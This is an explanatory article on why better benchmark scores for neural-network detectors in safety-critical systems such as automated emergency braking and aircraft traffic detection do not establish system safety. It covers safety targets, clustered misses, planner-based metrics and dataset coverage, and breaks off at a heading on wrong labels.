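# Improving neural network performance in safety-critical systems, and why better performance does not establish safety

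## What safety-critical means and what a performance score measures

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) lists nuclear plants, aircraft flight control, cars, power grids and healthcare as typical cases. Some of these systems now use neural networks for tasks such as finding pedestrians in camera images or lesions in medical scans. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers can raise a network's test score in many ways, but whether a higher score makes the surrounding system safe is a separate question. Stating that question precisely requires some terms from safety engineering.

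### Hazards, risks and targets

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian jumps clear. Risk combines the probability of the hazard with the severity of the harm.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers often fail to distinguish safety from what the designers wanted the system to do. In her example, a system requirement says that an automated car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could move into the correct lane at every junction and still break the safety requirement at most of them.

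A safety target is the highest rate of a hazardous failure that a regulator or manufacturer will accept. Civil aviation has the best-known ones. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the permitted probability falls as the severity rises:

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect on occupants | Permitted probability per flight hour, on the order of |
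|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion, comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, during work on Concorde, the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps the number because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record, but it also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as enough if experience indicates that the failure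 can happen.

Industrial safety functions have a similar scale, the safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4) of the standard IEC 61508. The target is a failure rate for a function that works continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability for one that works on demand, such as a manual shutdown (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*). The table in Pilz's *IEC 62061*, an equipment maker's guide to the related machinery standard, runs from 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁸–10⁻⁷ at SIL 3. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of around 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most critical systems, SIL 4 in industry and level A in aviation. That is one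 dangerous failure in some 114,000 years of operation. The paper contrasts this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent in ordinary AI work. The gap is surely large, but accuracy is a proportion of inputs and the target is a rate per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how often the system receives an input on which an error would be dangerous.

A footnote in the European Union's rules on fully automated vehicles gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing an automated driving system to market. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

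### An invented emergency brake

Suppose that a car brakes by itself when a neural network finds a pedestrian in the images from its front camera. Every number in this example is invented. An encounter, meaning one situation in which the car must brake for a pedestrian, occurs once per 100,000 km. The manufacturer accepts at most one missed encounter per 100 million km. Over that distance the car has

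100,000,000 km ÷ 100,000 km per encounter = 1,000 encounters,

so the brake may miss at most 1 encounter in 1,000.

The permitted miss rate depends on how often encounters occur as well as on the target. In a city where encounters are ten times as frequent, the same target permits only 1 miss in 10,000. At an average of 50 km/h, driving 100 million km takes 2 million hours, so the target is 5 × 10⁻⁷ missed encounters per hour. This is similar in size to the European figure, but a missed encounter does not always lead to a death, since the driver may brake or the pedestrian may step back. An encounter also lasts for many camera frames, so the requirement for a single frame must be calculated separately.

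### Random and systematic failures

The brake can miss a pedestrian because a memory cell in its computer flips from 0 to 1. Safety engineers call this a random hardware failure. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definition in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, which says such errors "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing or the procedures, and it recurs under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. Software failures are systematic. Khlaaf gives the example of a program in which two threads wrongly access the same variable at the same time.

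A network's own errors count as software errors. Zhang and Li point out that when training takes place only during development, the weights stay fixed afterwards and the network behaves deterministically. Some designs deliberately add internal randomness. Without it, if the brake's network fails on a certain image of a man in a dark coat on a wet road, it will fail on that image every time, in every car with the same software. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) classes biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors because they come from an imperfect design process, much as ordinary bugs do. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) leaves faults in the computer that runs the network to the existing standards.

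Replacing a worn part restores a machine's original reliability, but a fresh copy of the network has the same faults as the old one. A second identical copy does not help as a backup either, because it fails on the same images as the first.

A finished network's errors are not random, even though its training is partly random. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* claims instead that all machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors. This is a fair description of training, which usually starts from random weights and always depends on which examples the developers happened to collect. After training, the uncertainty is about when a vehicle will encounter an image on which the network fails.

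Kläs and colleagues argue that this uncertainty justifies a probability target for learned components, even though existing standards set none for software. They reason that some systematic faults will survive every effort to remove them, and that engineers can estimate how likely real use is to activate those faults. Khlaaf holds that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not uncover the design problems behind the failures. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because she is objecting to the hardware practice of assigning a failure rate to a part. A network has a failure rate only for a given operational profile, which states how often each kind of situation occurs in use. If a car moves from a sunny city to a dark and snowy one, the rate changes even though the network's weights stay the same. Her objection that failure rates do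 not uncover design problems still holds. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 does not show whether the misses are scattered or nearly all involve children.

### What a score counts

A neural network consists of layers of computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes them through a fixed function to the next layer. In supervised learning, the usual method for a detector, developers supply images with the correct answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the disagreement between outputs and labels. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a shift from deduction to induction, because training derives rules from data instead of programmers writing them. Reviewers therefore have no written rule for recognizing a pedestrian that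 they can check.

Developers normally divide their labelled images into three sets. They adjust the network's weights on the training set, then use the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings, such as the confidence above which the car should brake. They hold back the test set until the end, because a network can reproduce the answers for its training images and still do badly on new ones. In safety engineering, however, "validation" means confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A good result on a validation set does not confirm this.

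Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 500 contain a pedestrian. Accuracy is the share of all images that the network labels correctly. Recall is the share of the 500 pedestrian images that it labels "pedestrian". The false-alarm rate is the share of the other 9,500 that it labels "pedestrian".

| Network | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
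| Never outputs "pedestrian" | 500 | 0 | 95.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector, high threshold | 5 | 19 | 99.76% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Same detector, lower threshold | 1 | 95 | 99.04% | 99.8% | 1.0% |

The useless network in the top row reaches 95% accuracy because most images are empty. The other two rows are more awkward. Lowering the threshold removes four of the five misses, yet accuracy falls, since the extra false alarms outnumber the pedestrians gained. A developer who selected the version with the highest accuracy would pick the one that misses more people. (This does not make false alarms harmless. A car that brakes hard for nothing on a motorway creates a hazard for the traffic behind.)

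These figures describe performance, which is a score on a chosen metric over a chosen set of images. Reliability and robustness are different properties, though people often use the words as if they meant the same thing as performance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, takes its definitions of both from international standards. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. For the detector, this could mean a year of city driving without a missed encounter, which a single pass over 10,000 images does not measure. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, such as how much of the detector's 99% recall remains in fog or behind a dirty lens.

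A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Safety is a property of the car in use more than of the detector. A mediocre detector may be safe enough in a vehicle that moves slowly around a fenced yard, while a much better one may be unsafe at 100 km/h, where the car needs a long distance to stop. Assurance, in the definition that Kläs and colleagues use, is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The brake could be safe without anyone having such grounds, and then nobody would be in a position to approve it.

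### From a better score to a safe system

The inference at issue is a short one: the network scores better, so the system is safe to deploy. "Better" only compares two networks, so grant in addition that the new score reaches the figure that the safety target calls for. The conclusion still does not follow without three more premises:

1. The score measures the hazardous errors.
2. The test supports the claimed failure rate, at the required confidence, in the conditions of real use.
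3. The behaviour of the component settles the behaviour of the system.

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a component that recognises stop signs for an automated vehicle. A wrong output endangers someone only if the component misses a stop sign and gives no warning of doubt. False detections and misses that the component marks as doubtful do not count towards this hazard. The target of fewer than 2 in 1,000 therefore applies only to unflagged misses, and the test uses only images that contain stop signs. Overall accuracy on images with and without stop signs would not measure the rate of unflagged misses.

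They require 99.99% statistical confidence. To show a miss rate below 2 in 1,000 at that confidence, a test on 100,000 stop-sign images must produce fewer than 149 misses, even though 2 in 1,000 would be 200. Small tests provide much weaker evidence. A network that misses 1 pedestrian in 200, five times the rate allowed per encounter for the invented brake, would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 500 independent pedestrian images.

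The stop-sign calculation also depends on the images being a representative sample of German public streets. NIST likewise says that test sets for measuring accuracy should represent the conditions of expected use. But some uses can fall outside the tested scope, because vehicles cross borders and authorities redesign signs. Kläs and colleagues count all such uses as failures, since nobody can sample them representatively. If these uses make up 0.05% of the total, the failure rate that the test must demonstrate drops from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000.

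A component can perform well or badly without the whole system doing the same. If a vehicle's camera network misses a stop sign, the vehicle may still avoid a hazard because it may combine the camera with other sources of information. An emergency brake's network may detect a pedestrian, but the car may still hit him because the output came too late or the road was icy. Khlaaf objects to parts-based analysis because it leaves out failures that emerge only at the level of the system. The FAA likewise expects manufacturers to consider an aircraft's systems both separately and in relation to one another.

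## Turning a safety target into requirements on the network

Engineers derive the requirements on a component from the harm that a failure could cause. In the functional hazard assessment, they list the vehicle's functions, how each could fail and how each failure would affect people. The severity of the effect sets a target for the function, which the engineers then divide among the parts. If one of the parts is a neural network, someone must still convert its share of the target into a score that a developer can measure on images.

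### One detector in two aircraft

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents a hazard assessment for a network that looks for other aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such a system, did the work jointly from 2020 to 2021. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes pictures, the network draws a box around each aircraft it finds, and conventional software joins the boxes from successive pictures into tracks. The detector either advises a pilot or feeds the flight computer of a fully autonomous aircraft.

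| Loss of traffic detection | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, no traffic on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Announced, traffic on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, no traffic on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, traffic on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The bottom row matters most. A pilot who gets no warning may still see the other aircraft through the window in time. For the autonomous aircraft, the assessment assumes no help from air traffic control or other avoidance equipment, so the same silent failure is catastrophic. The probability of failure permitted on the FAA's scale therefore drops by a factor of a hundred, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, even though both aircraft use the same network.

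The milder class assumes, as Cima and colleagues state, that the crew stay as alert to traffic as they would without the detector. If pilots come to rely on the detector, the left-hand column is too lenient.

The network must also meet requirements on false detections. Cima and colleagues classify misleading detections on the autonomous aircraft as catastrophic, because the flight computer could respond by pitching the nose down close to the ground. A developer therefore cannot meet the target simply by lowering the detection threshold until the network misses nothing.

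### From a severity class to a number

Aviation standards apply numerical targets to hardware but require rigorous development for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the available guidance on machine learning does not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement from a safety objective. He works through the derivation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

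Losing the warning is a minor failure, since the pilots are supposed to be watching for signs anyway, and the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lose the warning) leaves 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the learned component misses. Pai assumes an average of two signs per flight, so he halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The component has 12 images in which to find a sign, a number that follows from the taxiing speed (up to 30 knots), the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds), the braking capacity and the required detection distance (85 metres). Ordinary software confirms the sign once enough of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order. The developers then have to decide how many detections are enough and how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

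The invented emergency brake needs the same treatment. Its target allows 1 missed encounter in 1,000. Suppose that the camera delivers five frames before it is too late to stop, and that the car brakes if the network finds the pedestrian in at least three of them. The car then misses the encounter when the network fails on three, four or five frames. If the network misses the pedestrian in 4% of frames, and a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, the probability of a missed encounter is

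10 × 0.04³ × 0.96² + 5 × 0.04⁴ × 0.96 + 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.0006.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four frames out of five, respectively. The result is within the target of 0.001, and a frame miss rate of up to about 4.7% would still meet it.

Now suppose that whenever the network misses a pedestrian, it misses him in all five frames. The voting rule then achieves nothing, and the network misses 4% of encounters as well as 4% of frames, which is forty times the target. To meet the target, the frame miss rate would have to fall to 0.1%. Requiring only two detections out of five would cut missed encounters to about 0.001% if misses were independent, but would leave them at 4% if misses persisted across all five frames. It would also make the car brake more often when no pedestrian is there.

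Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small share of persistent misses can greatly increase the risk. Suppose a tenth of the missed frames come from encounters in which the network never detects the pedestrian, and the other misses are independent. The frame miss rate is still 4%, but the probability that the car misses the pedestrian throughout an encounter is about 0.0044, more than four times the target. A requirement of "at least 96% recall per frame" is therefore incomplete unless it also limits how misses may cluster.

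### Why misses cluster

Some misses last only one frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies objects that a detector finds in one frame, misses in the next and finds again in the one after. Voting over several frames corrects these misses.

Cima and colleagues explain when an error is likely to persist from one frame to the next. If the network fails at an isolated point, where changing one pixel might restore the right answer, it will probably get the next frame right. If it fails in a region where it had little training data, or where the task is intrinsically harder, the error is likely to continue because the next frame lies in the same region. For example, a man in a dark coat on an unlit road looks almost the same a tenth of a second later. Five nearly identical frames therefore provide much less than five independent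 chances to detect him.

Tracking software often assumes that each object produces a detection with a fixed probability at every time step, independently of earlier steps. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes this as the standard model but calls it unrealistic for complex detectors with frequent updates, because their detections at nearby times are "highly correlated".

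The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the number of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle while the car's perception failed in controlled ways. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate, but only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. This is a reason to set the brake's requirement on whole encounters, with a limit on the longest gap, rather than on separate frames.

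### When the average improves and the risk rises

Clustering also occurs across encounters, because a network may be weak on one kind of pedestrian or one kind of road. Suppose that 1% of the brake's encounters happen on unlit country roads, where the car is faster and a collision does ten times as much harm. A software update improves the network on all other roads and makes it worse on these. (The recall figures here are per encounter and fall far short of the target, which keeps the arithmetic readable.)

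| Encounters | Share | Recall before | Recall after | Misses per 100,000 before | Misses per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 990 | 396 |
| Unlit country roads | 1% | 90% | 60% | 100 | 400 |
| All | 100% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 1,090 | 796 |

Overall recall has improved, and the car misses fewer people. But if each miss on a country road counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, total harm rises by a factor of about 2.2, from 990 + 1,000 = 1,990 units to 396 + 4,000 = 4,396. The update reduces risk if a miss on a country road is less than about twice as harmful as an ordinary one, and increases it otherwise.

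Engineers can guard against this by setting a requirement for each group as well as for the average, if they know the groups, which are often hidden in the data. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes a global requirement, a local requirement and an operational tolerance for networks that output a number, such as a predicted change of course. Companies do not always have such rules. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), an industrial study of perception for automated vehicles, links shifting performance goals to inconsistent thresholds and unclear policies on regressions, which are cases that a new version handles worse than the old one.

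The weights also need a source. *EPSM* (2025) uses statistical models that depend on the type of object to estimate the effect of a possible collision, and it separates collisions between vehicles from collisions with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, take a physical quantity instead. For a missed object they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object stands still at distance R, the car's speed is v and the system takes time t to react, the necessary deceleration is

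v² ÷ 2(R − vt).

They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so a car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at about 3.7 m/s² to stop before reaching a pedestrian 30 metres away. If the network detects the pedestrian only at 15 metres, the car must brake at 8.9 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² they take as the limit of emergency braking. For a false detection, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily.

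On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. An ordinary score counts these errors the same as the dangerous ones. Their examples also include a persistent error, in which a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. They recommend the method for finding and ranking failures, but say it cannot replace tests in which the car responds to what it perceives.

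### Linking misses to crashes

Once the errors are ranked, we still need to work out how many of them the safety target allows. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) provides a calculation for this, which addresses a gap in earlier safety arguments. For instance, a template by Bloomfield and colleagues includes one sample claim that a vehicle will have at most 89 crashes per million miles and another that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it doesn't explain how the second figure supports the first.

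Salay and colleagues connect the two levels through what they call a hazardous misperception pattern. This is a driving scenario together with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pattern,

crash probability = probability of the scenario × probability of the error sequence in that scenario × probability of a crash given both.

Only the middle factor depends much on the detector. They split it further by conditions that make detection harder, such as crowding or rain, and then express it in terms of errors on single frames. This produces a set of narrow metrics, each counting one dangerous kind of error in one scenario under one condition.

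In the worked example, an automated vehicle driving at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and its detector processes ten laser scans, or frames, per second. Simulation and simple physics showed that, in the worst case, the vehicle crashes if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

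| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate assumed, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of that bound, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because Salay and colleagues had only 67 crowded frames and so had to allow for a much higher true miss rate. More test data from crowded streets might lower the bound more than a better network would.

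They then multiply by the frequency of the scenario, assuming a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, and arrive at 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. A reader could mistake this for an hourly rate similar to aviation targets and wrongly conclude that the evidence rules out an unacceptable crash rate, but it is a probability per frame. At ten frames per second, it amounts to roughly 0.008 per hour, or one crash in about 125 hours of driving. The true rate is probably lower, because they also assume that every sequence with 14 misses ends in a crash, but the evidence cannot rule out a rate far above any acceptable target.

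The calculation also treats the 55 frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. If one stopped car in a thousand is of a kind the detector never finds, the crash probability per approach is at least 0.001, ten times their bound. The method makes the link between frames and crashes explicit, but its result is reliable only if the assumption about correlation holds. Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for typical and atypical cars as future work. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the template and the same count of nine plus five missed frames, and treats a miss as hazardous only if the car lies within a defined region of interest.

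The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Those crashes involved human drivers, though, and an automated car may crash in situations the catalogue doesn't include.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Working out the dangerous error sequences for every scenario is laborious. Planner-centric metrics offer a shortcut by measuring how much a perception error changes the car's planned path. The planner is the software that chooses this path based on the objects the perception system detects.

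Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. For each moment of the next four seconds or so, it outputs a probability for every 30-centimetre square in which the car might be. They run it twice on the same scene, first with the true objects and then with the detected ones, and compare the two outputs:

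PKL = sum over future moments of D(plan from true objects ‖ plan from detected objects).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, so a perfect detector scores zero and larger values are worse.

When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, the planner-based score worsened more if the vehicles were close or fast. The standard score for that dataset, a blend of average precision and measures of box accuracy, hardly changed. They also picked 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with the planner-based score.

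This is evidence that the metric matches intuition better than the standard score. It is weaker evidence about safety, since the test involved no driving and Philion and colleagues doubt that all the workers understood the task. The metric also measures how much the plan changes, not the resulting harm, so a needless stop could score worse than a near miss. The planner learned from ordinary driving, and if people on the pavement have little effect on its plans, failing to detect a child at the kerb will worsen the detector's score only slightly.

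The result also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) shows how much planners can differ in closed-loop simulation, where the car's decisions determine what happens next. Given perfect knowledge of the objects in view, one planner handled 89.7% of the test events successfully and another only 56.8%. A method that improved detection helped the first planner with all three detectors tested, mainly by reducing collisions, but helped the second with only two of them.

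Other recent metrics use geometry and need no planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe position errors from unsafe ones. If the detector places an obstacle too near, the car stops early, but if it places the obstacle too far away, the car may hit it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks whether the detected box covers the side of the object that faces the car, and validates this metric against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Collision rates are a better test of the metric than human opinion, although these collisions are simulated.

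Developers can also use the planner to decide where the detector should look. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this by inserting hypothetical objects into the planner's input. On 155 simulated routes that required braking, the method missed the fewest necessary braking episodes and caused the fewest needless hard stops. The paper notes that the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety".

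### No complete definition of a pedestrian

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a frame contains a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues define a perception error as a departure from a function that gives the correct output for every input, but nobody can write that function down. Pai calls it "usually unknown", and Salay and colleagues say that engineers prefer machine learning for such tasks because the tasks are hard to specify.

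Labels take the place of the missing definition. People draw boxes on the images, following instructions that cannot foresee every case. They must decide what to do about a man who is nine-tenths hidden by a van, a child on a scooter, someone lying in the road or a figure on a poster. Cima and colleagues note that human labels of the same thing are likely to vary slightly. Shared omissions are more dangerous. If the instructions leave out people in wheelchairs, both the training and test labels omit them, and a network that ignores wheelchair users can still have perfect recall.

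Categories can fail on the road in the same way. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, the car's software had classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle.

Engineers can specify parts of the task. Salay and colleagues cite a requirement from earlier work on pedestrian crossings that the system must determine a pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres. Engineers can test this once everyone agrees on who counts as a pedestrian. They could also drop the pedestrian category and require the car to brake for any object above a certain size in its path. This would cover the wheelchair and the scooter, but the car would also brake hard for an empty cardboard box.

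## Improving the data

A neural network learns only from its examples, however carefully engineers write the requirements. Cima and colleagues therefore give data its own steps in their development process for aviation. Before training, developers collect, label and process images according to the requirements. Later, an independent check confirms that the data met those requirements and that developers used it correctly throughout.

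### Deciding what the data must cover

EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) presents two years of research that a consortium including Airbus Protect did for the regulator. It describes a good dataset as complete, meaning it sufficiently covers the whole range of operating conditions, and representative, meaning its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in real use.

The consortium found a trade-off between the two, which the invented brake illustrates. Only 1% of its encounters happen on unlit country roads, so a representative set of 10,000 encounters contains about 100 of them. If the developers collect more until these roads make up half the set, the network has more examples of them to learn from, but the average score no longer estimates performance on the road. With the recall figures from the earlier software update (99.6% on ordinary roads and 60% on unlit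 ones), average recall is 79.8% on the half-and-half set but 99.2% on the road. Developers can correct the average by weighting each group by its true frequency, if they know it.

Completeness is difficult even to count. Suppose the operating conditions have ten attributes, such as lighting, weather, road type and the pedestrian's clothing, and each attribute has five values. The number of combinations, or cells, is

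5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

A million images would fill about a tenth of these cells if each image fell into a different one, and images of ordinary traffic would fill far fewer because many would share a cell. Developers can settle for covering every pair of values. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 cells, and every image fills 45 of them. But a dataset can include dark coats at night, dark coats on wet roads and wet roads at night, yet no dark coat on a wet road at night. Covering every triple requires filling 15,000 cells and can still leave out combinations of four values.

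A filled cell is also weak evidence, because its images still differ in many ways and the network may handle some and fail on others.

The consortium tested a graph-based search that lists the most general combinations a dataset lacks. If the dataset has no wheelchair users at night, the search reports that pair once instead of listing every kind of weather and road in which it is missing. The results depend on how many images of a combination count as enough, and the method suits a small number of attributes with distinct values. It cannot find a gap in an attribute that nobody recorded. This limitation is hard to avoid on public roads, where the variety of possible scenarios is endless (*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, 2025).

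### Finding rare cases

Collecting images is easier than finding the useful ones. A single vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), but most of it shows routine events such as cruising on a highway or waiting at a traffic light. Developers have to search these recordings for the few minutes that show unusual events.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which operates automated taxis, searched driving logs for defined categories of events, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in and debris on the road. The search used fixed rules and a language model that can process images, and it kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the original distance.

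The rules use labels from Waymo's existing software, including detected objects and their tracks, so a pedestrian the software never detected is unlikely to trigger a rule about pedestrians. Reviewing the selected miles shows how many are ordinary, but not how many rare events the search discarded.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) ranks images by the rarity of their contents. If n of N images contain a certain element, its score is

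log((N + α) ÷ (n + α)),

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a collection of 100,000 images, an element that appears in 10 of them scores about 9.2 with natural logarithms and a small α, and one that appears in 80,000 scores about 0.2. The image's score is the sum over its elements, adjusted so that a long list of common objects does not make a scene look rare. People then checked the 1,000 highest-ranked scenes by hand, partly to remove objects that a model had invented.

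Measuring how much a search misses requires checking every image. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had annotators spend eight months inspecting all 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs and people on crutches. They then tested how well existing search models found the same classes. If 40 images show a wheelchair, the score is the share of those 40 that appear in the search's top 40 results. The best model averaged 17.9%. Typical errors included returning ambulances for "medical staff" and dirty windscreens for fog. Training one of the weaker models on the new annotations raised its score from 11.9% to 15.6%.

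Mined data can still help a detector considerably. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) looked for pedestrians and cyclists in video from roadside cameras in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They ran five general-purpose detectors over the video and kept frames in which at least three agreed on several such people. Labelling only 100 of these frames raised the number of labelled pedestrians and cyclists from 1,260 to 2,352.

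They retrained a small detector on the enlarged set, leaving out people in dense crowds, and compared several versions of it with the original:

| Version chosen for | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average precision | +17.5% | −2.5% | +4.2% |
| Best recall | −9.9% | +26.1% | −39.2% |
| A balance of average precision and F1 | +14.5% | +12.8% | −6.1% |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, average precision summarises detection quality over many confidence thresholds, and F1 balances precision and recall. All changes are relative to the original detector. The version with the best summary score misses slightly more people than the original, so the choice between them again depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Bogdoll and colleagues chose each version on the same images they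 used to report its score.

The mined frames also over-represent people who are easy to detect. On labelled images, each of the five detectors found only 25% to 44% of the pedestrians and cyclists, and a frame entered the set only if three detectors agreed. The manufacturer of the invented brake could also collect footage whenever a driver brakes hard and the network has detected nobody. This would catch some of the network's own misses, but only those where the driver noticed the pedestrian.

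Even a deliberate search for rare events can leave a large gap in a dataset. Researchers spent two years collecting recordings and filtering them for bad weather, road closures and accidents to build the dataset described in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), but 88% of its thousand scenarios take place in daylight.

### Choosing what to label

Labels are expensive, particularly for three-dimensional boxes, so developers rarely label all the data they have collected. In active learning, they use the current network to help choose what to label. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) describes the usual loop. Software selects images from the unlabelled pool until it reaches a budget, people label them, developers retrain the detector on the enlarged set, and the loop repeats. A common rule is to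 select the images for which the network's predictions are least certain.

Choosing which data to label can greatly reduce the amount needed. On KITTI, a public driving dataset, *HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) matched the average precision of a fully trained detector with 24% of the samples. It estimated uncertainty partly from each object's distance and the number of laser points on it. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), which selects single objects instead of whole images, reached full performance for a one-camera detector with 50–60% of the labelled boxes.

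These results show that developers can reach the same average score for less money, but not that the detector fails less often or on the same objects as before. A developer could spend the savings on labelling rarer cases, but the selection rule may not find them. *IDEAL-M3D* reports that uncertainty-based rules tend to select objects whose depth is ambiguous, which uses much of the budget on one kind of difficulty. Bogdoll and colleagues add that active learning generally struggles with rare classes because researchers designed it mainly to cut labelling costs.

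Choosing images to label by the network's uncertainty is especially likely to miss confident errors. If the brake's network outputs "no pedestrian" with 99.9% confidence for a person lying in the road, that image goes near the end of the labelling queue, and the error may remain after every round of labelling and retraining.

### Wrong labels

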